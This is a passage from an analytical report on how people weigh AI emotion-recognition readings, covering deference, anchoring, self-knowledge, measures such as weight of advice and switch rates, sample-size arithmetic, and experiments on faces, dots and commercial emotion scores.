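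A person can also give a system too much weight for good reasons. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, criticises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The experimenters told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the test, the experimenters reversed some of the AI's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Collins objects to calling people biased for relying on what the experimenters told them. That is fair to the participants, but they still gave the AI more weight than it deserved. In a workplace, the fault would lie with whoever supplied the 85% figure, and training staff to resist automation bias would be the wrong remedy.

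Collins adds that when an AI really is better than people, people more often give it too little weight than too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That evidence comes from many kinds of task, and it applies to emotion readings only if the AI judges what a person feels more accurately than people do.

### Whether to defer to a better judge

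Some philosophers think that a person who knows a source to be more reliable should adopt its answer without weighing it against their own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view AI preemptionism when the source is an AI, because the output replaces the user's own reasons. The main support is a track-record argument that if the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make the answer less accurate.

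The handler's ratings show where preemptionism goes wrong. If her errors and the panel's are independent, the panel's rating is typically off by 10 points, while the best combination of the two is off by 8.9, even though her own rating is less accurate. Giving the panel any weight between 0.6 and 1 beats copying it. But if she weights the two equally, as people often would out of politeness, the typical error is 11.2, and she would have done better to copy the panel. Preemptionism is therefore false as a general rule, but it is good advice for someone who has nothing independent to add or who would give her own opinion too much weight.

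Lange rejects it for other reasons. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know, and an opaque output gives them nothing to reason with once they have set aside their own grounds. Lange instead proposes treating the output as one strong reason among others. Under this approach, users defer by default unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself (as with a bad phone line), the system shows signs of systematic bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

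The last condition will apply to many emotion readings. A score based on tone of voice leaves out the roadworks and the fact that the man is claiming for his late wife's car. So although the rule sounds like deference with exceptions, the handler would still have to judge most calls herself. Lange also accepts that few current systems meet the requirements for authority, which include sustained accuracy and a way for users to detect failures.

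*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further, arguing that even a highly accurate AI has no genuine expertise and that people have no epistemic obligation to rely on it. This may be right about the word "expertise", but it doesn't reduce the weight the AI's readings deserve. A thermometer has no expertise either, but a parent who trusts a hand on the child's forehead over it is making a mistake.

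Jovchevski and colleagues make the argument against deference that depends least on accuracy, basing it on a distinction between weak and strong automation bias. A handler with the weak form never looks at the contrary evidence, so in terms of the formula she has no rating of her own to combine with the panel's. A handler with the strong form has her own rating but gives it too little weight. Either handler may end up copying the panel. This raises her typical error slightly if the panel is unbiased, from 8.9 points to 10, and more if the panel is 15 points too negative, from 13.4 to 18.

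Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence. They think the strong form wrongs the people affected even when it causes no error. Their argument, borrowed from the debate over autonomous weapons, is that decisions that gravely affect someone should pass through a human who can appreciate what is at stake and justify the decision by the facts of the case. A person who has seen evidence against the system's reading, and answers only that the system is usually right, has not justified the decision by those facts or exercised the judgement the organisation put them there to provide.

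This deference may be rational, because the person trusts the system more than her own shaky opinion. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, though without much confidence. The AI rates the applicant a high risk. The officer knows that its data underrepresent people with irregular gig-economy incomes like this applicant's, but he defers because it has generally done well. He is biased because he ignored a specific reason to expect an error in this case, and so gave the rating more weight than it deserved. The example doesn't show that deferring is wrong when no such reason exists.

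They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as an AI's recommended it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. This is better evidence of excessive reliance on AI, because players were given no obvious reason to think an AI would judge their partner better than an expert would.

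A doctor who believes a blood test over her own impression is also relying on a track record, and nobody thinks she has wronged the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves allow for such cases. The duty to judge is most convincing as a duty to look at the case, check for signs that it is an exception, and be able to explain the decision afterwards. None of that requires giving an accurate reading less weight than it deserves. If the handler's rating adds nothing, using it makes the result worse for the caller, to whom the duty is supposed to be owed. The argument also concerns decisions with grave consequences, such as detaining a patient, and has much less force when the question is whether to transfer a call.

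### Authority over one's own feelings

The caller can also say that he isn't angry. Most philosophers think people know their own mental states more securely than they know the outside world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026). Few still think people are infallible about them. In the entry's example, Kate trusts her mother but comes to believe that she doesn't, because her therapist mistakenly told her so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a normally reliable friend falsely accuses someone of being angry and convinces them. Both mistakes come from accepting someone else's reading, so these cases don't easily justify letting a machine's reading overrule a person's own.

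People can also misjudge their own emotions without any influence from an AI. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) describes being stuck with the dishes when his wife remarks that he seems angry. He sincerely looks for the anger, doesn't find it and denies it. He is wrong, as he says he usually is in such situations: "My wife reads my face better than I introspect."

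If a wife can do this, software might too, but that is hard to show. Working out how much weight a reading deserves requires knowing how large the person's own errors are, and no independent instrument measures feelings. The Stanford entry calls this the problem of calibration: even a brain scan can identify pain only because researchers first matched scans to what people reported. A system scored against self-reports can never beat them, because every disagreement counts as the system's mistake, and one scored against observers can beat self-reports only at predicting observers' judgments. Schwitzgebel's wife has years of other evidence, presumably including times when he later admitted she was right, which a panel four minutes into a call lacks.

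Self-reports therefore deserve a great deal of weight, but not all of it, because people also have motives to hide what they feel. Suppose a clinician asks each of the 135 flagged patients whether they are distressed, and that half of the distressed patients deny it, while 95% of the others truthfully say they are not. About 110 patients will deny being distressed, but 20 of them will be distressed, so a denial lowers the probability from 30% to 18%. About 25 will say they are distressed, and 20 of them, or 80%, will be right. On these assumptions, a "yes" is slightly stronger evidence than the flag, since it multiplies the odds of distress by ten instead of eight, while a denial only roughly halves them. A denial could count as evidence of distress only if distressed people denied being distressed more often than people who are fine, which is hard to believe.

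Psychiatric staff nevertheless sometimes treat denial as a symptom. Slack and Barclay describe a psychiatrist in Munich who mistook a young man's true claim to be related to the Soviet leader for a delusion. They warn of testimonial injustice, in which listeners believe people less than they should because of prejudice against their group, and they expect supposedly objective data to make it worse. They conclude that a result from such a tool should at most prompt a conversation and never by itself justify detention or forced treatment. For any flag that is wrong as often as this one, the arithmetic supports doing no more than starting a conversation.

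On another view, people's authority about their own feelings has little to do with accuracy. The Stanford entry traces this view to readings of Wittgenstein. It holds that taking people's word about their own minds is a social rule, and that someone who answers "I'm sad" with "no, you aren't" has broken it. *Who gets to say how you feel* formalises a similar idea. It proposes a right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions, and adds a penalty for contradicting the user to the quantity that an emotion-reading system minimises. The penalty gives the user the final say without making their account any more likely to be true. That is reasonable for a mood diary but riskier for a clinic, where patients may be hiding how bad they feel.

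Even if a reading deserves full weight, it may be wrong to take it. Prégent (2026), a philosopher at Leiden University, argues that greater accuracy can be a reason to restrict emotion recognition, because people need some discretion over which feelings they show. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina fears that a system that could recognise emotions and predict how they affect people's behaviour would make manipulation easier. For example, if a call-centre display helps agents choose when to close a deal, more accurate readings would make it more useful to them but also more troubling for customers.

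## Measuring how much weight people give a reading

To tell whether its handlers give the panel too much weight, a call centre first needs to know how much weight they give it now. Asking them is unreliable, because people are often poor judges of what influenced them. The methods below come from research on advice in general. None of the experiments described here used an emotion reading, although one included detecting sarcasm. The same arithmetic works for emotion readings, but the typical values may differ.

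### Ratings before and after the reading

In the standard experiment, a person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. Researchers then calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a handler rates a caller's anger at 40 out of 100, the panel shows 70, and she changes her rating to 55. She has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the panel's reading, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the panel, a weight of 1 means she adopted its number, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The deserved weight is a fraction of the same distance, so the two are directly comparable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. They also cite a study in which general practitioners gave an AI system's cancer-risk estimates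 a mean weight of about 0.54.

The formula is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close, and undefined when they are equal, because it then divides by zero. If the handler says 69, sees advice of 70 and then drops to 60 because she has remembered something the caller said, her weight is −9. In an average, that one case cancels out eighteen cases with a weight of 0.5. In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) had students estimate how much of a news article a human had written, and lost 4.4% of the observations because the advice matched the first estimate exactly.

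Researchers deal with extreme values in different ways, which makes their averages hard to compare. Many cut weights off at 0 and 1, which hides whether anyone moved away from the advice or overshot it. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to count crowds in photographs and discarded weights above 2 or below −1. In their first experiment they also dropped 14 people who had always adopted the advice or always ignored it. A call centre should keep such people in its data, because it most needs to know about handlers who copy every reading.

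Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice. As they acknowledge, it loses the direction of the change. A handler who goes from 40 down to 25 after seeing 70 has a weight of advice of −0.5, but the variant gives her 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the panel.

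A better solution is to estimate one weight from all the cases together by regression, which finds the mix of first estimate and advice that best predicts the final estimate. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend a version that allows for differences between people. If a handler moved 5 points when the panel was 2 points away and 15 points when it was 30 away, the weights are 2.5 and 0.5, and their average of 1.5 is misleading. A simple regression of the distance moved on the distance to the advice gives 0.51, because the larger gap counts far more. Rosbach and colleagues point out that if the person and the system work from the same information, as when a handler and a panel both react to a raised voice, their estimates rise and fall together and it is hard to separate their contributions by regression.

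Neither method detects when a reading only makes someone more confident in her first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found in six experiments that people often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it, but became more confident that it was right. A handler who says 68 and sees 70 may keep her rating and stop listening for signs that she is mistaken. To detect this, the experimenter also has to ask how confident she is before and after she sees the reading. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes a measure based on the probabilities people assign to every possible answer, which captures changes in both their best guess and their confidence.

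### Whether people use the reading, and how far they then move

An average weight of 0.5 may not match the weight that any one person gives a reading. Suppose the handlers would all have rated a caller 40 on their own, and the panel shows 70. If half of them ignore the panel and half adopt its number, the caller gets a 40 or a 70 depending on who picks up, and never the 55 that a weight of 0.5 would produce. Real data often look somewhat like this. Himmelstein (2022) found in several data sets that weights clustered at zero and at one, with the compromises in between. Anyone reporting an average should therefore also show the spread of individual weights.

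*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) divides responding to advice into two stages. A person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation), then how far to change their answer (integration). More than 1,100 online workers did tasks such as dating paintings or spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts. They marked their answer on a slider between two labels, saw advice and could then move the slider. Everyone saw the same advice, but half were told that it came from an AI and half that it came from people. Participants counted as having responded to the advice if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

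Depending on the task and the label, that happened in 34% to 54.5% of answers. The label changed how often people responded by about six percentage points, but among the answers that did change, the researchers found no significant difference in how much weight the two labels received. A single average would have combined how often people used the advice with how much weight they gave it. If people use the advice in 40% of cases and give it a weight of 0.6 when they do, the overall average is 0.24. The average rises to 0.30 if they use the advice in half the cases at the same weight, or if they still use it in 40% but give it a weight of 0.75. The first change affects more callers, while the second affects the same number more strongly.

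The way a study presents its data can also hide a difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots data from the same experiments as final beliefs against first beliefs. People's responses to the two labels look much alike on that graph, and a six-point gap in how often they respond is easy to miss.

The two-stage model has held up fairly well since, though not in every detail. When Fu and Hanaki fitted it to their own data, the source of the advice affected both stages. A large gap between the first estimate and the advice made people more likely to use the advice but more cautious about how far to move. If handlers behave the same way, one who has put a caller at 20 and sees 90 will probably raise the estimate but stop short of 90. The slider also creates a problem, because people who are already almost certain have no room to move further in the direction of advice that agrees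 with them, so they count as not responding even if the advice impressed them.

### Yes-or-no judgements

A handler who only has to record whether the caller is angry can't move halfway. For such decisions researchers use the switch rate, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates only from cases where the person and the system disagreed at first:

switch rate = cases in which the person changes to the system's answer ÷ cases in which their first answer differed from it

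It suits categories and flags, while *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends the weight of advice for numerical ratings.

The switch rate needs a control group that sees no advice, because people change their minds when they are asked twice. Say handlers disagree with the panel on 200 recorded calls and switch to its reading on 50 of them, a rate of 25%. A second group hears the recordings twice while the panel's readings stay hidden. On 200 calls where this group's first answer differs from the hidden reading, 16 answers change to match it, a rate of 8%. The effect of showing the reading is then 17 percentage points. The control group's answers can move toward a reading they never saw because, if the panel is fairly accurate, a first answer that conflicts with it is more likely than usual to be a mistake, and people correct some of their mistakes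 on a second hearing.

The pathology experiment had no such group, and its experts never assessed the images twice without the AI estimate. Some of the changes that brought assessments in line with the estimate, both helpful and harmful, would probably have happened anyway.

Switch rates should also be reported separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong, because a combined score can rise without people getting any better at recognising wrong advice. This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. The share of "appropriate" responses, in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. It rose because people followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Someone who always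 followed it would have scored 75%.

A switch rate leaves out people who would otherwise have declined to judge. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement in 35% of cases without AI advice and in 1% with it. When money depended on the answer, the figures were 39% and 7%. A form for recording emotions should therefore include "can't tell", and the control group will show how often people choose it without the panel. If the only options are "angry" and "not angry", the results won't show whether handlers have stopped admitting they don't know, which may be the panel's largest effect.

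### When people see the reading first

Most real screens show the reading from the start, so there is no first estimate to compare with the final one. Research has mostly studied people who make an estimate before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a procedure with several steps and only four showed the advice from the beginning (some did both). A call centre also can't measure the panel's influence from its records. Handlers' ratings will be high when the panel's are high, even if the handlers never look at it, because both sets of ratings are based on the same caller.

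Random assignment gets round this. The experimenter plays everyone the same recording, but shows half of them a high reading and half a low one, chosen by chance. Then

pull = (average rating after the high reading − average rating after the low one) ÷ (high reading − low reading)

Suppose the readings are 70 and 25, and the groups give average ratings of 47 and 41. The ratings differ by 6 points and the readings by 45, so the pull is 6 ÷ 45, or 0.13. The experimenter sets the gap between the readings, and so can avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

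The method comes from research on anchoring, where the pull can be much stronger than 0.13. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. Those given the higher demand set sentences almost 8 months longer, a pull of about 0.36. The judges knew that a computer science student was playing the prosecutor.

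A third group that rates the recording without a reading is needed to show how much each reading changed the ratings. If its average is 42, the high reading raised ratings by 5 points and the low one lowered them by only 1. This difference matters in a clinic because a false "distressed" and a false "fine" have very different consequences. Group averages can also hide differences between people who ignore readings and people who copy them, and testing with an absurd reading may understate the influence of readings because people dismiss it.

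A reading may change how people rate an emotion without changing what they decide to do. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors*, found that high and low anchors had a large effect on doctors' judgements of risk but made no difference to the treatments they chose. A handler may likewise rate a caller as angrier after a high reading and still deal with the call herself. The experimenter should record both the rating and what the person then does.

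### Anchoring or deference

The high-low comparison borrows its design from anchoring research, but a pull of 0.13 doesn't prove that anchoring occurred. Anchoring pulls estimates towards a number whether or not the number is informative. In a classic experiment that Collins retells, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates averaged 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, again a pull of 0.36. An AI system's output, unlike the wheel's number, is supposed to be relevant to the question, so someone who moves towards it may be treating it as evidence.

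In a student-prediction experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction. Those with the most time disagreed more often with the AI's wrong predictions, which the researchers took as evidence that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it when they have time. Collins objects that the researchers could observe only whether people disagreed. The same pattern would appear if people accepted the AI's answer by default and overruled it only when they found a clear reason to, since finding reasons takes time. Collins calls this second process deference.

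The objection is right about that experiment, but a different design could answer it. Participants would rate the same recordings after seeing a high or a low number. Half would get the number from the emotion-reading system, and half would draw it themselves, for example by rolling dice, and then see it in an identical panel. Deference should disappear for the dice, because nobody has a reason to think a random number is informative, while anchoring should remain. If the pull were 0.40 for the system and 0.10 for the dice, about a quarter of the system's influence could be anchoring and the rest deference, assuming the two add up. Because participants would roll the dice themselves, researchers also wouldn't have to lie to them about where the number came from.

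*Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a German dissertation on the overuse of worthless advice, comes close to this outside emotion research. Participants were told that some of the numbers they saw were random and had no validity. They gave a lot of weight to advice from supposedly competent advisers, but the dissertation reports that they could not completely discount the random numbers. So both processes probably operate when someone looks at a panel, and Collins's alternative doesn't explain all of the effect.

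A second test would vary how accurate people believe the system to be, using two systems whose true accuracy is known. People who defer to a reading should give it more weight when they believe the system is more accurate, but people who merely anchor on the number should not. Telling handlers the panel's true accuracy can help those who defer too much because they overestimate it, but would do little for those whose ratings drift towards any number on the screen.

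### Measuring influence in a live process

Most organisations already have an override rate, the share of readings that staff reject or change. A low rate alone doesn't show how much weight staff give the readings. Suppose two call centres each process 1,000 readings and override 30, a rate of 3%. At the first, the panel is wrong 30 times and the handlers catch every error. At the second, it is wrong 200 times and they miss 170 of the errors. The rate can also be low because handlers would have chosen the same labels without the panel, or because they never looked at it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates the last possibility from the others in a forecasting game where players sometimes had to type in a code to see a piece of advice. A call centre whose readings open with a click can log the clicks to check whether handlers opened them.

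An organisation can test directly whether staff notice errors by planting wrong readings. It picks recordings for which it has good evidence of what the person felt, attaches a wrong reading to some of them and counts how often reviewers accept it. Rastogi and colleagues did this by reversing eight of the AI's 36 predictions. Some reviewers would have made the same mistake unaided, so others have to judge the same recordings without a reading. The test also needs correct readings, because a fall in accepted errors may only mean that people trust the system less in general. Collins noticed that whatever made people in the Rastogi experiment follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones.

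Planted errors can easily be too obvious. Anyone would catch a reversed label on a furious caller, whereas the system's own mistakes may occur mostly on calls that people also find hard. Replaying real errors from past calls is better. The errors used in the test should also be rare, because reviewers who see them often will rightly start to trust the system less, and the test will then have changed the weight they give its readings.

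Nobody outside the test should bear its consequences. Planting a reading of "calm" on a live call from a suicidal patient would be indefensible, so wrong readings belong in closed cases or training material, or at least in a queue where a second person checks every result before anyone acts on it. The test should also be fair to staff. Collins notes that experimental economists forbid deception partly because it makes participants distrust experimenters, and an employer has even more trust to lose. It can tell reviewers in advance that some cases will be tests without saying which ones, and it shouldn't quote them an accuracy figure that the planted errors have made false.

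Random withholding does not require showing handlers deliberately false readings. The system analyses every call, but the handler's panel stays blank on a random share of them. The call centre then compares how handlers responded to calls the system labelled "angry" when the label was showing and when it was hidden. If they escalated 30% of these calls with the label showing and 20% with it hidden, the label caused one extra escalation for every ten calls. No other method here measures the effect on real decisions about real callers. The comparison does not show whether the extra escalations were right, so the call centre still has to ask some callers how they felt.

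A blank panel may itself influence people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people respond differently to advice when the system sometimes gives none. Participants in one group got advice on six of eight tasks and were told that the AI would speak up when its input was judged beneficial. Handlers who believe something similar about the panel may read a blank as "nothing to worry about" and give more weight to the readings they do see. They should know that chance alone decides when the panel is blank. Even then, a handler who has relied on the panel for a year may do worse without it than one who never had it, so the comparison measures the panel's influence on the staff as they are now.

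Withholding a reading is fair to callers only while there is real doubt about whether it helps. Few people would object to hiding the reading during a complaint about an insurance claim. But if a clinic already has good evidence that its flag finds distressed patients whom staff would miss, hiding the flag at random means knowingly missing some of them. The clinic could still test the flag on old recordings, or hide flags at random and reveal them all before the end of the day.

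### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the call centre wants to be able to detect the difference between escalating 30% and 20% of the calls labelled "angry". By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the power) of finding one of this size if it does exist. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula. The average of the two rates is 0.25, and the number of cases in each arm, with and without the reading, is

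n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)²

This comes to about 293. Detecting smaller effects takes far more cases. To tell 25% from 20%, the call centre would need about 1,100 cases in each arm.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but cases handled by the same person are correlated. Some handlers escalate everything and others almost nothing, so a handler's twentieth case adds less information than a new handler's first. If each handler takes 20 cases and the correlation between cases within a handler is 0.1, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. Each arm then needs about 850 cases from 43 handlers.

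The factor of 2.9 applies if each handler works either always with the reading or always without it. If the panel goes blank at random on half of every handler's calls, each handler serves as their own comparison, and the required sample falls back to roughly 293 per arm, as long as the panel affects all handlers about equally. This smaller sample is a strong reason to randomise by call.

Only calls labelled "angry" count towards these numbers. If the panel gives that label to one call in twenty, reaching 293 per arm takes nearly 12,000 calls in total, and reaching 850 per arm takes 34,000. A large call centre handles that many in a few weeks. A clinic that makes 1,000 check-in calls a year can't run such a test on live cases, and would learn more by having its staff judge a well-chosen set of recordings.

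## What happens when people judge others with a reading in view

Few experiments have shown people an emotion reading and measured how it changed their judgement of someone else. Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran the most thorough of these, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They found that an AI's past answers can influence how people judge a new case even before they see the AI's answer to it.

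### Sad and happy faces

The researchers first tested 50 people without AI help. Each person saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and chose whether the faces were on average "more sad" or "more happy". Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, in one of 50 proportions, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer for every array. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when the figure was 57%, compared with 52% afterward.

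Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad. The network magnified the bias because the answers were noisy. People had been right only 63% of the time, and when the faces are a poor guide to the answer, a program can improve its predictions by choosing the more common answer more often. Two more training runs confirmed this. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", the network reproduced the 3 points. When the labels were random with the same tilt, it classified every array as more sad, because that answer matched 53% of the labels and the faces didn't help predict them. Labels for real expressions are noisy too, since observers often disagree, so a commercial system could magnify a slight bias among its labellers in the same way.

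Next, 50 new participants did 150 trials alone and 300 with the network. In the trials with the network, they gave their own answer, then saw the network's for two seconds and could change theirs. They switched in 32.7% of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of those where it matched. In a supplementary experiment, people who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer changed 4% of their answers. That figure covers all trials, not just disagreements, but the gap is far too large for second thoughts to explain.

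A switch rate of 32.7% doesn't by itself show automation bias. The network was right on 66% of arrays, so if the new participants were about as good as the first group, it was right slightly more often than they were when the two disagreed. Without other information, they would have been slightly more accurate if they had switched every time. But the network classified 65% of the arrays as more sad when only half of them were, so its "more sad" answers were right about 62% of the time and its "more happy" answers about 73%. Ideally, participants would have followed the "more happy" answers more readily.

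More worryingly, people became more likely to answer "more sad" even before they saw the network's answer. When they worked alone, 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". With the network, 50.7% of their first answers were "more sad" in the first block of trials, and 61.4% were in the sixth and last block. Anchoring on the network's answer to the current array can't explain this, because people hadn't seen that answer yet. They had picked up a general tendency to answer "more sad" from the earlier trials. Glickman and Sharot point out that this may be rational for someone who thinks the network is the better judge.

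Drift of this kind makes influence harder to measure. Suppose a handler would once have rated a caller's anger at 40, but after months with a panel whose readings are too high, she rates it at 50 unaided. The panel shows 70 and she settles on 60. Her weight of advice, measured from 50, is 0.5, but she has moved two thirds of the way from 40 to 70. Hiding the panel on random calls would also miss the shift from 40 to 50, because she would still rate the caller at 50. Glickman and Sharot measured the drift only while people were still working with the network, so how long it lasts is unknown.

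### The label and the answers behind it

Another 50 participants followed the same procedure with other people's answers and switched in only 11.3% of disagreements. Their first answers didn't drift. This could be because they thought less of human advice or because the advice was different. The human answers came from 50 people who had studied the original group's answers before judging new arrays. About 55% of their answers were "more sad", compared with 65% of the network's. To separate the two explanations, Glickman and Sharot added two groups of 50 and misled them about the source of the advice.

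| Who gave the answers | What participants believed | Switches after disagreement | "More sad" first answers, first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11.3% | No significant change |

The label affected how often people switched much more than the true source did. Averaged over the two sources, people switched in 32% of disagreements when they believed the answers came from an AI, and in 14% when they believed the answers came from a person. The true source made a difference of only about three percentage points. Participants who saw human answers labeled as AI switched almost as often as those who saw the network's answers with the same label.

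The drift depended on both the source of the answers and their label. It was largest when participants saw the network's answers labelled as an AI's, and roughly half as large when either the answers or the label was human instead. The source mattered at least partly because the network's answers were more biased. Participants who saw the network's answers with the AI label moved about three quarters of the way from their starting rate to the network's 65%, while those who saw them with the human label moved about a third of the way. Those who saw human answers labelled as an AI's ended up at 54.6%, almost exactly the rate of the people whose answers they had seen. The label may therefore also have strongly affected how far participants drifted relative to the bias in the answers they saw, although figures for single blocks of trials are imprecise.

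The size of the label effect may also have changed. Glickman and Sharot were already paying participants before April 2022, so at least some of their data predate ChatGPT. People who have since used AI every day may trust an AI label either more or less than those participants did.

### Whether people notice the influence

Glickman and Sharot tested whether people notice when an algorithm influences them, using a task unrelated to emotion. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one was too high by 25 points on average, and one was right on average but typically missed by about 25 points in either direction. In each trial with an algorithm, participants gave their own estimate, then chose how much weight the algorithm's should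 get in a joint answer, and only then saw the algorithm's estimate, so they couldn't copy it.

With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. That is a small share of the algorithm's 25-point bias, but 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks averaged 5 points too high, and their bias grew by about a point per block. Exposure to the correct algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by about 3.6 points in a longer version with 50 other people. An accurate panel might likewise improve a handler's ear, while one that reads too high could make it worse.

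Afterwards, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm about one point higher than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had equally large effects, and conclude that people underestimated the biased one's influence. The calculation is somewhat fragile, because it compares a change in bias with a change in error, and one of their two methods divides by people's initial bias, which was close to zero on average. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. People rated the biased algorithm as no more influential than the noisy one, yet only the biased one had shifted their estimates in a particular direction. The faces experiment didn't include this question, so the evidence that people are unaware of the influence comes from the dots experiment.

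People can also absorb a bias without receiving any advice. In a third experiment, 50 participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, for a second and a half at a time. Afterward, they chose White men 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. The experiment tested a stereotype about jobs, but a supervisor who walks past a display of emotion scores every day might be affected in a similar way.

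### Commercial scores and information about their fairness

*The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency* (Rhue, 2024) tested emotion readings from three commercial systems. The systems and a group of human labellers identified emotions in two sets of photographs of faces. The systems were probably Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Microsoft's service, which Rhue had recently audited, according to The Star's *US professor wants to expose the hidden bias in AI* (2022). The labellers also received the systems' scores and measures of how fair the scoring was.

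The labellers still relied on the scores to some extent and so repeated the systems' inconsistencies, which Rhue defines as mismatches between the expression on a face and the emotion label. The anchoring was weaker when the emotion was easier to recognise. People are particularly good at recognising happiness, so readings of anger or sadness probably sway them more. FaceReader, the program that did so much worse on East Asian faces, made most of its mistakes on those negative emotions. If other systems have the same weakness, people will rely most on readings of the emotions that the systems most often get wrong.

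Rhue's result about fairness information is the most relevant to whether informed staff will correct a biased system. Rhue found no evidence that labellers offset disparities by relying less on scores for the groups the system misreads while still relying on its scores for other groups. The information's effects varied by emotion, and some evidence suggests that it made the labellers' own judgements more inconsistent.

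The handler and panel from the earlier calculations show why a general loss of trust works poorly when the panel misreads only one group. Suppose it reads that group of callers 15 points too negatively, and the handler cuts the weight she gives it from 0.8 to 0.55 for everyone. Her typical error for the unaffected callers rises from 8.9 to 10.5 points, and her ratings of the affected group are still about 8 points too negative. If that group's scores were corrected before she saw them, she would not have to remember which callers' scores to doubt.

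Rhue also found that the three systems were highly inconsistent with one another. Rhue's earlier audit of basketball players, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, found similar inconsistency. Face++ rated Black players as angrier, whereas Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous, and did so only when their expressions were ambiguous. If staff anchor on the score they are given, what they see in an applicant's face depends partly on which supplier their company chose.

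An earlier experiment on beauty suggests how large such effects can be. In *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder* (Rhue, 2019), online workers rated photographs of 26 Miss America contestants. Their ratings averaged 70.5 out of 100 when they saw no score, and 73.9 when they saw scores from the program Face++, which averaged 80.1. Seeing the scores moved their ratings 36% of the way towards the program's, an effect about as strong as that of the prosecutor's demand on judges.

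Rhue concluded that the program's scores anchored ratings of beauty but not guesses of age. The conclusion about age is doubtful. For beauty, the analysis measured how far each rating was from the program's score in either direction. For age, the reported effect matches the signed difference, in which guesses above and below the program's estimate cancel out. If direction is ignored, guesses were on average 6.3 years from the program's estimate when workers couldn't see it and 3.9 years when they could, a reduction of 39%, compared with 28% for beauty. So the experiment gives little reason to think people resist a reading when the question has a factual answer.

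The same experiment suggests that people can adopt a program's bias. Workers' unaided beauty ratings were not significantly related to skin tone, but when workers could see the program's scores, ratings fell by about 3.2 points for each step towards darker skin on a six-step scale. The program's scores fell by only about 1.7 points per step, so anchoring can't account for the whole effect. With only 26 faces, chance may also have contributed a good deal.

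### A score beside a video

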